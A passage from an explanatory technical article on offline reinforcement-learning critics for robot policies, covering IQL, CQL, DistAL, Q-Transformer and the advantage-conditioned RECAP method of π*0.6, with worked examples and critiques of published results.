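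1. A state-value network $V(s)$ learns an upper expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over the recorded actions.
2. An action-value network $Q(s,a)$ learns the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the recorded next state.

An expectile is a generalised average. The ordinary average minimises squared errors that all count equally. For a $\tau$-expectile, the errors of values above the estimate get weight $\tau$ and those of values below it get weight $1 - \tau$:

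$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u < 0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose a quarter of the recorded actions in a state have a value of 0.8 and the rest have a value of 0.4. Then $V$ is 0.50 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.575 at $\tau = 0.7$, 0.70 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.79 at $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 0.8, the highest recorded value.

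IQL can estimate the next state's value without evaluating unseen actions because $V$ takes only the state as input. Ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions in $s'$, whereas IQL uses $V(s')$, which reflects the better actions that the robots took in states like $s'$.

Using two networks also separates good actions from lucky outcomes. Kostrikov and colleagues warn against applying the expectile directly to the recorded targets, because a high target may come from one lucky transition. $Q$ therefore averages over the outcomes of each action, and $V$ takes the expectile only over actions.

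The policy then learns by imitating recorded actions with weights proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it prefers high advantages. This keeps the policy close to what the robots did, so IQL also limits improvement. If the data contain no good action for a state or similar ones, the policy has none to imitate there.

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high $\tau$ lowered IQL's total benchmark score by 16.2%. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds a newer method on IQL, gives 0.7 as the typical $\tau$ and uses the lower of two critics' estimates as an extra precaution.

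Robot teams have adopted IQL more readily than large ensembles. *ROVE* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots, lists the fleet system of Wang and colleagues among those that use IQL or a variant of it. That system uses only recorded actions to compute the critic's targets, but its policy still learns from the critic's gradient at generated actions.

*ROVE* drops the action-value network and applies the expectile to a bootstrapped state value. This lets the critic also learn from videos of people, which contain no robot actions. But the expectile is now taken over outcomes as well as actions, which Kostrikov and colleagues warned against.

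A test in *ROVE* suggests that an optimistic critic can amplify noisy labels. When a person takes over the humanoid, the first movements are often hesitant, so the method places a large penalty at the end of this phase to keep it from looking like part of a good recovery. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%. *ROVE* attributes the drop to this amplification. The evidence is weak, because with 20 trials per setting the difference is three trials.

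### A state that only one episode reached

IQL separates luck from skill by averaging over outcomes, so it needs more than one outcome. Suppose 100 recordings show a robot gripping a shirt by the collar. In 99 of them the grip is firm, and 80% of those episodes succeed. In the other one the grip is loose and the shirt slides half out, but the robot catches the hem and the episode succeeds. No other recording shows a half-dropped shirt.

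The catch in this recording could be a skill that works 90% of the time or a fluke that works 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success, no discount and a separate stored value for each case, IQL learns a value of 1 for the catch. It also learns 1 for the half-dropped state, for any $\tau$, because that state has only one recorded action.

The error then moves back one step, because the loose grip led to a state valued at 1 and so also gets a value of 1. At $\tau = 0.9$, the value of holding the collar is about 0.82, which gives the loose grip an advantage of +0.18 and the firm grip −0.02. If the catch was a fluke, the loose grip is really worth 0.2 and its advantage should be about −0.6, yet the critic rates it above the firm grip.

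An ensemble may not lower the value of the catch, because all its critics train on the same recording and can all estimate that value as 1. CQL does not lower it either. The half-dropped state has one recorded action, so if the new policy also chooses it, the ratio in the penalty is 1 and the correction is 0. CQL does penalize the loose grip, which makes up 1% of the recordings at the collar. If the new policy chose it 10% of the time, its value would fall by $9\alpha$.

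More recordings would settle the question quickly. The chance of five successes in five attempts is 59% if the catch works 90% of the time, and 0.03% if it works 20% of the time. In practice one network covers many similar states, so catches of other garments can supply some of the missing evidence, but they can also mislead if, for example, a towel is easier to catch than a shirt.

### What pessimism costs for rare recoveries

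CQL would have penalized the loose grip just as much if it had been the better choice. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic methods in general have this problem, because a penalty cannot always distinguish an unreliable action from a good one that the data rarely contain. They add that a penalty can spread through the network to similar recorded actions, and through bootstrapping to earlier states.

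The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose many episodes reached the half-dropped state. In 90% of them the robot let the shirt fall and started again, which succeeds half the time. In 10% it caught the hem, which succeeds 70% of the time. The best policy always catches. Under CQL, training in effect chooses the policy that maximises its value minus

$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

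With $\alpha = 0.05$, that policy catches the hem 28% of the time, compared with 10% in the recorded data. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it always catches the hem.

For a fixed $\alpha$, the penalty depends on the action's share of the recordings, not on how many times it was recorded. A catch recorded 1,000 times in 10,000 visits gets the same penalty as one recorded ten times in 100, although the evidence for the first is much stronger. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. Based on the formula, one reason may be that random attempts make the good actions a smaller fraction of the data. A fleet's clumsy attempts could dilute its good recoveries in the same way.

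Kumar and colleagues' guarantee partly answers this objection, because the $\alpha$ it requires shrinks as data accumulate. But a rare state gains visits slowly, so it benefits last. Ensembles address the objection more directly by penalising disagreement among critics, so a catch with 1,000 recordings should lose little value, however small its share of the recordings. An and colleagues even argue that a policy should be free to take unrecorded actions when the critics predict their value with confidence. Even with an ensemble, though, a catch with two or three recordings can still lose a lot of value.

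IQL has no penalty to remove. A high $\tau$ moves a state's value towards the minority of good outcomes, so a catch in 10% of the recordings can raise the value of the half-dropped state. *ROVE* uses an expectile for this reason and argues that an average over failed attempts, hesitant takeovers and good recoveries underestimates what the robot could achieve from the same state.

Dong and colleagues correct the critic without a blanket penalty. They train a second critic, $Q^\mu$, to estimate the value of the behaviour policy and add a term that pulls the main critic towards it:

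$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow y + \eta\,\big(Q^\mu(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. If the target $y$ stays fixed, repeated updates settle at the weighted average $(y + \eta Q^\mu)/(1 + \eta)$. Suppose $Q^\mu$ is 0.7 for the catch and $\eta$ is 0.5. An inflated target of 0.95 then falls to 0.87, and an over-pessimistic target of 0.40 rises to 0.50. Unlike a penalty, the pull can correct both overestimates and underestimates.

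However, it is only as good as $Q^\mu$. If one lucky episode reached the half-dropped state, the second critic learns from the same episode and also gives the catch a value near 1. Dong and colleagues report better scores than existing methods on D4RL, but all of their evidence comes from simulation.

Pessimism may be worth using even if the robot loses some good recoveries. If it wrongly gives up a catch, it loses the time it takes to start again, whereas if it keeps repeating a catch that succeeded by luck, it will drop the object in most attempts. Either mistake does little harm with shirts, but pessimism is easier to defend with glassware.

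### Distance from the training data as a reward

DistAL applies a form of pessimism to the reward instead of the critic. O'Mahoney and Havoutis start from the training method of Amin and colleagues, which gives a constant penalty for each step and a further penalty for failure. A critic trained on this reward mainly learns how many steps remain and how likely failure is. It learns only indirectly, from later failures, that a secure grasp is better than one that barely holds the object.

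DistAL replaces the constant cost with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene looks. It takes the vision encoder of the VLA, the part that turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and runs it on all the images that trained the original policy. For each new image $o_t$ from deployment, the software finds the ten most similar training images and averages the distances to them:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \big\lVert f(o_t) - z_j \big\rVert$$

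Here $f(o_t)$ is the encoder's output and $z_j$ are the outputs for the ten nearest training images. The software rescales the result to lie between −1 and 0, so the penalty per step is close to 0 for a familiar scene and up to 1 for an unfamiliar one. The large penalty for failed episodes remains.

The critic is trained on Monte Carlo returns. Each step's advantage is the recorded return minus the critic's prediction, and the 30% of steps with the highest advantages get a positive label. The VLA then trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, and at run time it always receives the positive label.

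Like the critic in Amin and colleagues' work, this critic never scores unrecorded actions. But because each advantage estimate includes the outcome of the rest of the episode, a lucky finish raises the estimate for every earlier step.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis first tested whether distance predicts failure, using a measure that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of failed and successful attempts. Distance averaged over whole episodes scored 0.82 across four sets of tasks, and 0.94 for unplugging a network cable. For single steps, which matter more to a critic, the average score was 0.67. It was only 0.56 for pulling the lid off a pen, because those failures are mostly slips that the cameras do not show.

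The experiments then compared the original policy, a policy trained with the distance reward, and one trained the same way but with a reward of −1 per step. On two physical robot arms, the deployment data consisted of 50 attempts per task.

| Success rate (%) | Original policy | −1 per step | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging a network cable, real robot | 46 | 72 | 87 |
| Removing a pen lid, real robot | 42 | 48 | 52 |
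| Ten long tasks, simulated | 94.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Average including altered scenes, simulated | 75.1 | 77.2 | 78.4 |

The cable result is the most promising, although a 15-point gap with 50 trials per method is at the edge of what chance could produce. O'Mahoney and Havoutis treat the pen-lid results of the two rewards as a tie. The simulated gains over the constant cost are about one point, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. When the layout of the simulated scenes changed, both versions had 64% success, compared with 78% for the original policy.

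The distance measures how unfamiliar a scene is to the original policy, not how much data the critic has there, so it cannot show which of the critic's values to distrust. It also treats familiar scenes as better, which is often wrong for recoveries. Suppose a robot can finish from the half-dropped state by a catch that takes 40 steps through unfamiliar scenes, with a penalty of 0.8 per step, or by a restart that takes 90 steps through familiar scenes, with a penalty of 0.3 per step. The total penalty is 32 for the catch and 27 for the restart, so DistAL favors the restart. A constant penalty of 1 per step would favor the catch, with totals of 40 for the catch and 90 for the restart.

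O'Mahoney and Havoutis acknowledge that their reward may penalise a new but successful recovery, and that a policy could gain by staying in familiar scenes. They rely on the failure penalty to limit both problems, but do not test how much of the result depends on it. The failure penalty would not help in the example, because both routes end in success.

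## Q-Transformer: an action-value critic trained on demonstrations and failed autonomous episodes

*Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, extended pessimistic critics from simulation to physical robots, training one on camera images from 13 robots and more than 700 tasks. It used a single transformer, the type of network behind large language models, as both critic and policy. The network estimates the value of possible commands, and the robot executes the one with the highest value. This removes the risk of a separate policy network drifting towards overrated actions, but the robot immediately executes any overrated command that ranks highest. The robots and networks of 2023 were simpler than those of current VLAs, and later teams kept only parts of the method.

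### Splitting a command into eight choices

Each robot had one arm on a wheeled base and chose a new command three times a second. A command had eight dimensions: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation, one for the gripper and one for ending the episode. Chebotar and colleagues divided each dimension into 256 bins, which gives $256^8$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible commands. That is too many to check one by one for the maximum in the Q-learning target.

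Q-Transformer chooses one dimension of the robot's command at a time. From the instruction and the latest camera images, the network outputs 256 values for the first dimension, one per bin. After choosing a bin, it outputs 256 values for the second dimension, and so on. A bin's value is the expected return if the robot chooses that bin and then makes the best remaining choices. Finding the best command across all eight dimensions therefore requires computing $8 \times 256 = 2{,}048$ values.

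The reward is 1 at the last step of a successful episode and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.98. An average episode has 35 steps, or about 12 seconds, so the return at the first step of a successful episode of that length is $0.98^{34} \approx 0.50$. The network's final layer restricts every value to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns. This keeps estimates from growing without bound, but the critic could still give nearly every command a value close to 1, which would not help the robot choose between them.

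Training treats each dimension as if it were a separate step in time. Let $a_t^{1:i}$ be the recorded choices for the first $i$ dimensions at step $t$, and let $b$ be any bin of the next dimension. The target for the recorded choice in dimension $i$ is

$$y_t^i = \max_b Q(s_t, a_t^{1:i}, b) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 7$$

$$y_t^8 = r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1}, b)$$

The first seven targets contain no reward or discount, because the robot moves only after it has chosen all eight dimensions. Each maximum covers 256 values. Chebotar and colleagues prove that maximising one dimension after another gives the same result as maximising over whole commands, and that the updates converge. The convergence proof assumes the critic stores every value separately, which a neural network does not do.

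### One backup by hand

Researchers also call a bootstrapped update a backup. In an invented example, a robot has two dimensions, sideways movement and gripper, with three bins each. A recording shows that it moved right and closed the gripper, and the reward was 0. The critic's current values are:

| Choice | First bin | Second bin | Third bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step $t$, sideways | left 0.30 | straight 0.40 | right 0.45 |
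| Step $t$, gripper after "right" | open 0.20 | half-closed 0.35 | closed 0.50 |
| Step $t+1$, sideways | left 0.10 | straight 0.60 | right 0.30 |

The backup computes two targets:

1. The target for "right" is the highest gripper value after "right", which is 0.50.
2. The target for "closed" is the reward plus the discounted highest value at the next step, $0 + 0.98 \times 0.60 \approx 0.59$.

Training moves the value of "right" from 0.45 towards 0.50 and the value of "closed" from 0.50 towards 0.59. The increase in "closed" reaches "right" only in a later update. With eight action dimensions, a change in the next state's value takes eight updates to reach the first dimension, and a reward at the end of a 35-step episode takes 280 updates to reach the start.

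To choose a command, the robot compares the three sideways values and picks "right", then compares the three gripper values and picks "closed". It compares six values instead of the nine for all combinations. But an error in an early dimension can make the robot miss a good command. If the critic had wrongly given "right" a value of 0.35, the robot would have moved straight and never compared the gripper settings after "right".

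### Pulling unrecorded choices towards zero

The maximum still includes bins that no robot chose in that state, so it can pick one whose value the critic overestimates. Chebotar and colleagues therefore added a training target of 0 for the 255 bins not recorded in each state and kept the backup target for the recorded bin. In the example, "left" and "straight" get a target of 0, and so do "open" and "half-closed" after "right".

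Ordinary conservative Q-learning can push values below zero, the lowest return an episode can have.

If the critic stores every value separately, the learned value of a bin is a fraction of its target $y$. The fraction depends on $p$, the bin's share of the recordings in that state:

$$Q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/255}\; y$$

An action bin with 10% of the recordings keeps 97% of its target value. A bin with 1% keeps 72%, one with 0.1% keeps 20%, and a bin with no recordings has a value of 0. A moderately rare recovery therefore loses little value at a single choice, while a very rare one loses most of it.

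These losses accumulate because each target contains a value that has already shrunk. If the best bin makes up 30% of the recordings in every dimension, the value shrinks by about 7% per command. After 35 commands, only 8% of it would be left, even before discounting.

Each bin covers only 0.4% of a movement's range, so the bins next to the recorded one represent almost the same movement, yet their target is 0. Training therefore guards against overrating unrecorded actions, but it also leads the model to underrate good actions that are rare or slightly different from the recorded ones.

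### The observed return as a lower bound

The second guard replaces any target that is lower than the return the recorded episode really achieved:

$$y_t^i \leftarrow \max(y_t^i,\; G_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$. For the first step of a successful 35-step episode, the target is at least 0.50 from the first training update, so the reward no longer has to pass through 280 backups. This lower bound also stops the shrinkage from gradually lowering the values along successful episodes. In the two-dimensional example, if the episode succeeded ten steps later, the return would be $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, and both targets would rise to 0.82. If it failed, they would stay at 0.50 and 0.59.

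Chebotar and colleagues justify the guard by noting that the recorded returns estimate the behaviour policy's value, and that the best policy's value is at least as high. This is true of the average return, but a single return can be higher than any policy could achieve on average.

For example, if the final grip succeeds half the time whatever the robot does, and all episodes pass through the same steps, every step has a true value of 0.5, ignoring the discount. The critic learns 0.5 for the last step. One step earlier, the target is 1 for the successful half of the episodes. For the failed half, it is the critic's own prediction of 0.5, so the critic learns 0.75. It learns 0.875 two steps before the grip and 0.98 five steps before. If the grip succeeded only one time in ten, the critic would still learn 0.69 ten steps before it.

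The zero targets would not correct this error, because these actions are common in the recordings. The error also affects the choice of action, because five steps before the grip, this risky route would look almost as good as one that always succeeds. Using the observed return therefore speeds up learning and corrects values that are too low, but it causes overestimation wherever outcomes depend on luck.

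### Multi-step targets

Q-Transformer can also skip some of the backups so that information moves faster through the eight dimensions. The target follows the recorded choices up to the last dimension of the next command and uses the value there, rather than the value one dimension ahead.

The drawback is that the target depends on what the robot did next, even if that action was poor. If the robot in the example moved left at step $t+1$, the target would be based on the value of "left", about 0.10, instead of the value of "straight", 0.60. The target for "right" would then be too low, even though moving right was not a mistake.

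Chebotar and colleagues measured the trade-off on real robots:

| Training | Gradient steps | Picking up an object | Moving an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step targets, long | 582,960 | 97% | 80% |
| One-step targets, short | 136,920 | 92% | 67% |
| Multi-step targets | about a quarter of the long run | 94% | 88% |

The long run took 163 hours and the short one 40. Multi-step targets helped most on the longer of the two tasks, moving one object near another, where value information must propagate through more steps. At this dataset size, the bias from these targets seems to have done less harm than slow training.

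### The data and the real-robot results

The main dataset contained about 58,000 episodes, or roughly two million steps. About 38,000 were successful demonstrations, at most 100 per task, in which people steered the robots by remote control. The other 20,000 were failed attempts by robots running policies trained by imitation.

To make a fair comparison with the imitation baseline, Chebotar and colleagues removed the successful autonomous episodes, so that their method would see no more successes than the baseline did. This distorted the critic's values. If the autonomous policy performed a movement well half the time, only the failures remain in the autonomous data, so those values cannot be read as the chance that a movement succeeds in practice.

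The team tested the trained robots on 72 tasks in three categories. They compared Q-Transformer with three other methods:

- RT-1, a transformer that imitates the demonstrations and uses no failures.
- Decision Transformer, which learns to imitate actions given the return that followed them.
- Implicit Q-learning, trained on both demonstrations and failures.

| Category | Tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | Implicit Q-learning | RT-1 |
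|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects in and out of drawers | 18 | 64% | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| Opening and closing drawers | 7 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Moving an object near another | 47 | 71% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Average of the three categories | | 56% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Average weighted by number of tasks | | 66% | 39% | 43% | 42% |

The paper reports the fourth row and describes it as an average over the 72 tasks, but the numbers match an average that gives each category equal weight. The last row weights each category by its number of tasks. With this weighting, Q-Transformer still leads clearly, but its lead over the next best method is about 50%, not the reported 70%. Decision Transformer falls from second place to last.

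A larger experiment used about 115,000 successful episodes and 185,000 failures. Q-Transformer succeeded in 88% of trials, RT-1 in 82% and Decision Transformer in 78%. The team trained each model only once because of the cost, so the six-point lead over RT-1, which learns by imitation, could partly reflect chance. The result still suggests that a critic adds less when successful examples are plentiful.

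### How far the ablations show that value error was the problem

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Chebotar and colleagues ran most of theirs on a simulated picking task, where about 8% of the episodes were human demonstrations and the rest were noisy replays of them. The results were:

- Without the zero targets, performance collapsed.
- Without the observed returns, it also collapsed.
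- With the usual form of conservative Q-learning in place of the zero targets, success fell to about 8%, the same as the share of demonstrations.

The first result fits overestimation. The paper attributes it to rare actions whose values stayed too high and spread through the whole critic. The second result suggests underestimation, because removing a lower bound can only lower the targets. Without the bound, the critic probably failed to learn that early steps lead to success.

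Third, the usual penalty also raises the values of recorded actions that led to failure. The critic then becomes much worse at telling good recorded actions from bad ones, and the policy roughly reproduces the mixture of good and bad actions in the data. The zero targets do not raise the values of failed actions in this way.

These experiments show that the guards were necessary on one task, but they measured success rates, not the values themselves. A collapse in success could mean that the critic overrated unseen actions or that the large network failed to train. A direct test would compare the predicted values with the robots' success rates in the same states.

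A separate experiment came closer to such a test by using the critic to judge whether a robot could carry out a given task from its current position. The critic identified 93% of the feasible tasks, but only 58% of the tasks it judged feasible actually were, so many of its values were too high. Adding training episodes with a random wrong instruction and a reward of 0 raised the 58% figure to 76% and lowered the 93% figure to 89%.

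The added episodes did not make the robot better at executing tasks. The critic can become more accurate at estimating how value differs between instructions, which helps identify which tasks are possible, without becoming more accurate at estimating how value differs between similar movements in the same scene, which is needed to choose a movement.

The comparison with RT-1 doesn't isolate the effect of value error either, because RT-1 wasn't trained on the failures. Implicit Q-learning was trained on them and also avoids unrecorded actions when computing its targets, yet its average success rate was close to RT-1's. Chebotar and colleagues suggest that, in their simulated task, the implicit Q-learning policy stayed too close to the recorded behaviour to benefit from poor data.

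### Action-value critics since 2023

Predicting one action dimension at a time became harder to apply as robots and policies changed. Chebotar and colleagues noted that each added dimension lengthens the sequence. A current two-armed robot with 14 joints that outputs 50 commands per joint at once would need 700 predictions in a row, instead of Q-Transformer's eight.

One response was to reduce the number of bins. *Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network* (2025) uses a critic that picks a coarse interval and then a finer one inside it, so two levels of 16 bins can distinguish 256 settings with 32 values. Other teams stopped splitting actions into dimensions and trained the critic to score a whole action chunk. *CO-RFT* (2025) does this to fine-tune VLAs offline, so that each backup covers several commands instead of one.

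#### Large critics can get worse

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) found in *TQL* that larger transformer critics trained with bootstrapping performed worse. On five simulated tasks with cubes, average success fell from 46% to 6% as the critic grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters.

A transformer computes each output as a weighted mixture of its inputs, and in the large critics a few inputs received nearly all the weight. The value estimates also jumped abruptly between similar actions, which can lead a policy to settle on a false peak. Adding a training term that kept the weights spread out reversed the trend, and performance rose by 43% from the smallest critic to the largest.

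The same paper tested Q-Transformer's critic on 25 simulated tasks. It averaged 2%, the same as plain imitation, while implicit Q-learning averaged 10% and the paper's new critic 40%. The experiment paired Q-Transformer's critic with a separate policy network, whereas the original robot picks the best action bin directly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the complete 2023 method, but it shows that the critic does not work in every system.

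#### Critics beside a frozen policy

Many recent systems train a critic alongside a VLA that stays mostly or entirely unchanged. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic of about one billion parameters alongside a robot policy several times that size. At each decision, the policy proposes 32 or 64 action chunks, the critic scores them, and the robot executes a weighted average. Only the critic learns from new episodes, including failed ones.

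The critic's targets use the next chunk from the recording, but the robot still needs values for unrecorded actions when it compares proposals, and those values can be wrong. In an experiment on ten long simulated tasks, the unaided policy succeeded in 90.0% of attempts. Adding random noise to the proposals gave 89.5%, because the critic assigned spuriously high values to some of the jerky movements. Smoothed noise, or proposals drawn directly from the policy, gave 93.0%. With 200 attempts per setting, the difference between smooth and jerky proposals is seven attempts.

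The weighting also limits the harm from a wrong score, because one overrated proposal has much less influence on an average than on a maximum. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and with the settings that Giridhar and colleagues used, the best-scoring chunk gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. In the same setup, always executing the highest-scoring chunk levelled off at 95% after repeated rounds of practice, compared with 99% for the average.

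On two physical tasks, five rounds of 20 episodes raised the success rate from 40% to 90% for stacking cups and from 25% to 80% for sliding a card into a wallet. With retraining on only the policy's successful episodes, the success rates levelled off at 55% and 30%. There were only two tasks and few trials, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the failures contained useful information.

Other systems differ mainly in where the value of the next state comes from:

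- *Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to train a critic with only 2.7 million parameters of its own, which then steers a frozen VLA as it generates each chunk.
- *TEMPO* (2026) trains two critics and takes the next action from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so its targets can include actions that no recording contains.
- *OVOGO* (2026) uses an ensemble of five critics with ten action-value estimates in total, and bootstraps from a separate estimate of the state's value.

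The image encoders in these critics are often frozen too, which leaves fewer weights that bootstrapping can destabilise. But a frozen encoder may not capture details that matter for value, such as whether a gripper is touching a card.

#### Why many teams chose state-value critics

A state-value critic trained on recorded returns avoids the action-side error. It also takes no action as input, so an action chunk of 700 numbers is no harder to handle than a single command. According to *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), earlier robot systems preferred such critics because they are stable with large models, though *ALOE* itself returns to scoring actions.

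Current VLAs often generate movements by flow matching, which turns random noise into a chunk of continuous commands in several steps. These policies don't output discrete action bins from which software could pick the one with the highest value, so using an action-value critic requires sampling many chunks or passing gradients from the critic into the policy. Both methods expose the robot to the critic's errors on unrecorded actions. A state-value critic can instead score the recorded chunks before engineers retrain the policy. Amin and colleagues took this route with π*0.6 and left action-value critics to future work.

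## Advantage conditioning in π*0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 with a method it calls RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies" (RL is reinforcement learning). Amin and colleagues published the method in November 2025 and presented a revised version at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference (RSS) in July 2026. In RECAP, which DistAL modifies, a state-value critic labels the recorded actions as good or bad. The policy learns to imitate all of them with the label as an extra input, and at run time the label is always set to good.

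### The critic predicts the time to success

A person judges each finished episode on several quality criteria, such as how neatly the robot folded the shirt. The team combines these into the single mark of success or failure that determines the rewards:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

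The return in a successful episode is minus the number of steps remaining. Amin and colleagues describe the failure penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ only as a large constant. They rescale the values by each task's maximum episode length, so that all values lie between −1 and 0 and one critic can learn tasks of very different lengths.

The critic has the same design as the policy, but its vision-language backbone has 670 million parameters instead of about four billion. From the camera images and the instruction, it outputs a probability for each of 201 bins that cover the range of possible returns. Training minimises

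$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t H\big(R_t^B,\; p_\phi(V \mid o_t, \ell)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $R_t^B$ is the bin that contains the recorded return from step $t$, and $p_\phi$ is the critic's prediction. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the critic gave the correct bin a high probability. The value of a state is the average over the bins, where $v(b)$ is the return that bin $b$ stands for:

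$$V(o_t, \ell) = \sum_b p_\phi(V = b \mid o_t, \ell)\; v(b)$$

The critic can represent mixed outcomes because it predicts a distribution over returns. Suppose a robot that half-drops a shirt is equally likely to recover and finish quickly, with a return of −0.3, or to fail, with a return of −1. The critic can put half its probability on each return, but RECAP uses only the average, −0.65, to score actions. The spread of the distribution would not reliably indicate scarce data, because a critic trained on only one example of a half-dropped shirt may put nearly all its probability on that example's outcome.

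The value bins are coarse compared with the small differences that advantages depend on. If the bins are evenly spaced, each covers 50 steps, or one second, in a task with a 200-second limit. A movement that saves half a second would then raise the value by only half a bin.

Amin and colleagues accepted a less optimal critic because it was simple and reliable and still allowed large improvements over imitation. The drawback is that $V$ estimates the return of the policies that collected the data. In pre-training, this is the return people typically achieve when controlling the robots. In later rounds, it moves towards the return of a mixture of people and earlier versions of the policy.

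The published evidence for the critic's accuracy is a set of plots of its output over a few episodes. The value drops in one episode when the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, and in another when the robot tips over a water filter in a refrigerator. Amin and colleagues conclude that the critic correctly identifies mistakes. They do not report how often its assessment of an action matches a person's, or the result when the robot repeats the action, so the error rate of the labels is unknown.

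### Turning values into labels

When engineers fine-tune the policy for a particular task, they use the usual $N$-step advantage estimate with $N = 50$, which looks one second ahead:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

In the company's post announcing the model, Amin and colleagues illustrate the purpose of this with the example of an espresso machine. A robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle, but the mistake only becomes apparent later, when the robot struggles to insert it into the machine.

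Some invented numbers show how the formula assigns the blame. Suppose 80% of the recorded grips are straight and always lead to success 5,000 steps later. The other 20% are angled, and half of them end in failure, which counts as −10,000. One second after an angled grip, the value is then −7,500, the average of −5,000 and −10,000. One second after a straight grip, it is −5,000. Before the grip, the value is −5,550, including the 50 steps that the grip takes. The advantages are

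$$A_{\text{straight}} = -50 - 5{,}000 + 5{,}550 = +500, \qquad A_{\text{angled}} = -50 - 7{,}500 + 5{,}550 = -2{,}000$$

The critic gives an angled grip a low score even in episodes where the grip happened to work, but only if the critic has seen enough angled grips to recognise one on camera within a second.

In pre-training, Amin and colleagues use the whole rest of the episode instead:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} - V(o_t)$$

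With this formula, an angled grip scores $-5{,}050 + 5{,}550 = +500$ in a successful episode, the same as a straight one, and −4,500 in a failed episode. The average for an angled grip is still −2,000, but each label now depends on how the episode ended. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has higher variance. They use it because it needs only one run of the critic per example, so the software can compute labels while the policy trains, and because they found that it works well with large amounts of data from varied tasks. In the RSS version, they put the added training time at 5–10%. The sum in their appendix starts at $t' = 0$, which would include rewards from before the action. This is probably a misprint, because their general definition starts at $t$.

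An action gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$, which the team sets separately for each task:

$$I_t = \mathbb{1}\big(A(o_t, a_t, \ell) > \epsilon_\ell\big)$$

The settings differ between the three stages of training:

| Stage | Data | Advantage estimate | Share with a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, many tasks and robots | Rest of the episode | About 30% |
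| First fine-tuning | Demonstrations of the target task | None | All |
| Improvement rounds | Everything recorded for the task so far | 50 steps | About 40% of the policy's own episodes, and all corrections |

For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data had a positive label. Policies trained on demonstrations already succeeded often at this task but were slow, so a strict threshold selects the fastest movements.

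Amin and colleagues describe the pre-training threshold in two conflicting ways. In an appendix to the November 2025 paper, they choose it so that about 30% of the demonstration data have a positive advantage, which they estimate from a random sample of 10,000 data points. In the main text, and again in the RSS version, they set it to the 30th percentile of the values that the critic predicts for the task. The 30th percentile of the advantages would give a positive label to 70% of the data, and a percentile of the values would make even less sense. If the values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0, their 30th percentile is −0.35. An action would have to lose 70 seconds in a 200-second task to fall below that, so almost every action would have a positive label.

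The appendix is more likely to be right, because it directly gives the share of positive labels and describes the later stages in the same way. The open-source implementation documented in RLinf's *RECAP* also labels the top 30% as positive by default. Reproducing the method from the main text alone could result in very different labels.

### What the policy reads

π*0.6 is a version of the company's earlier model π0.6. Before it moves, the model writes out the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates an action chunk. During training, the software inserts the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" between the subtask and the actions. Because the label comes after the subtask, it can influence only the movements.

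The software leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the same network also learns to act without one. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big]$$

The first term trains the network to reproduce recorded actions without a label, and the second trains it to reproduce them with one. Omitting the label from 30% of the examples weights the two terms 30 to 70, which corresponds to $\alpha \approx 2.3$. Amin and colleagues use this dropout instead of tuning $\alpha$.

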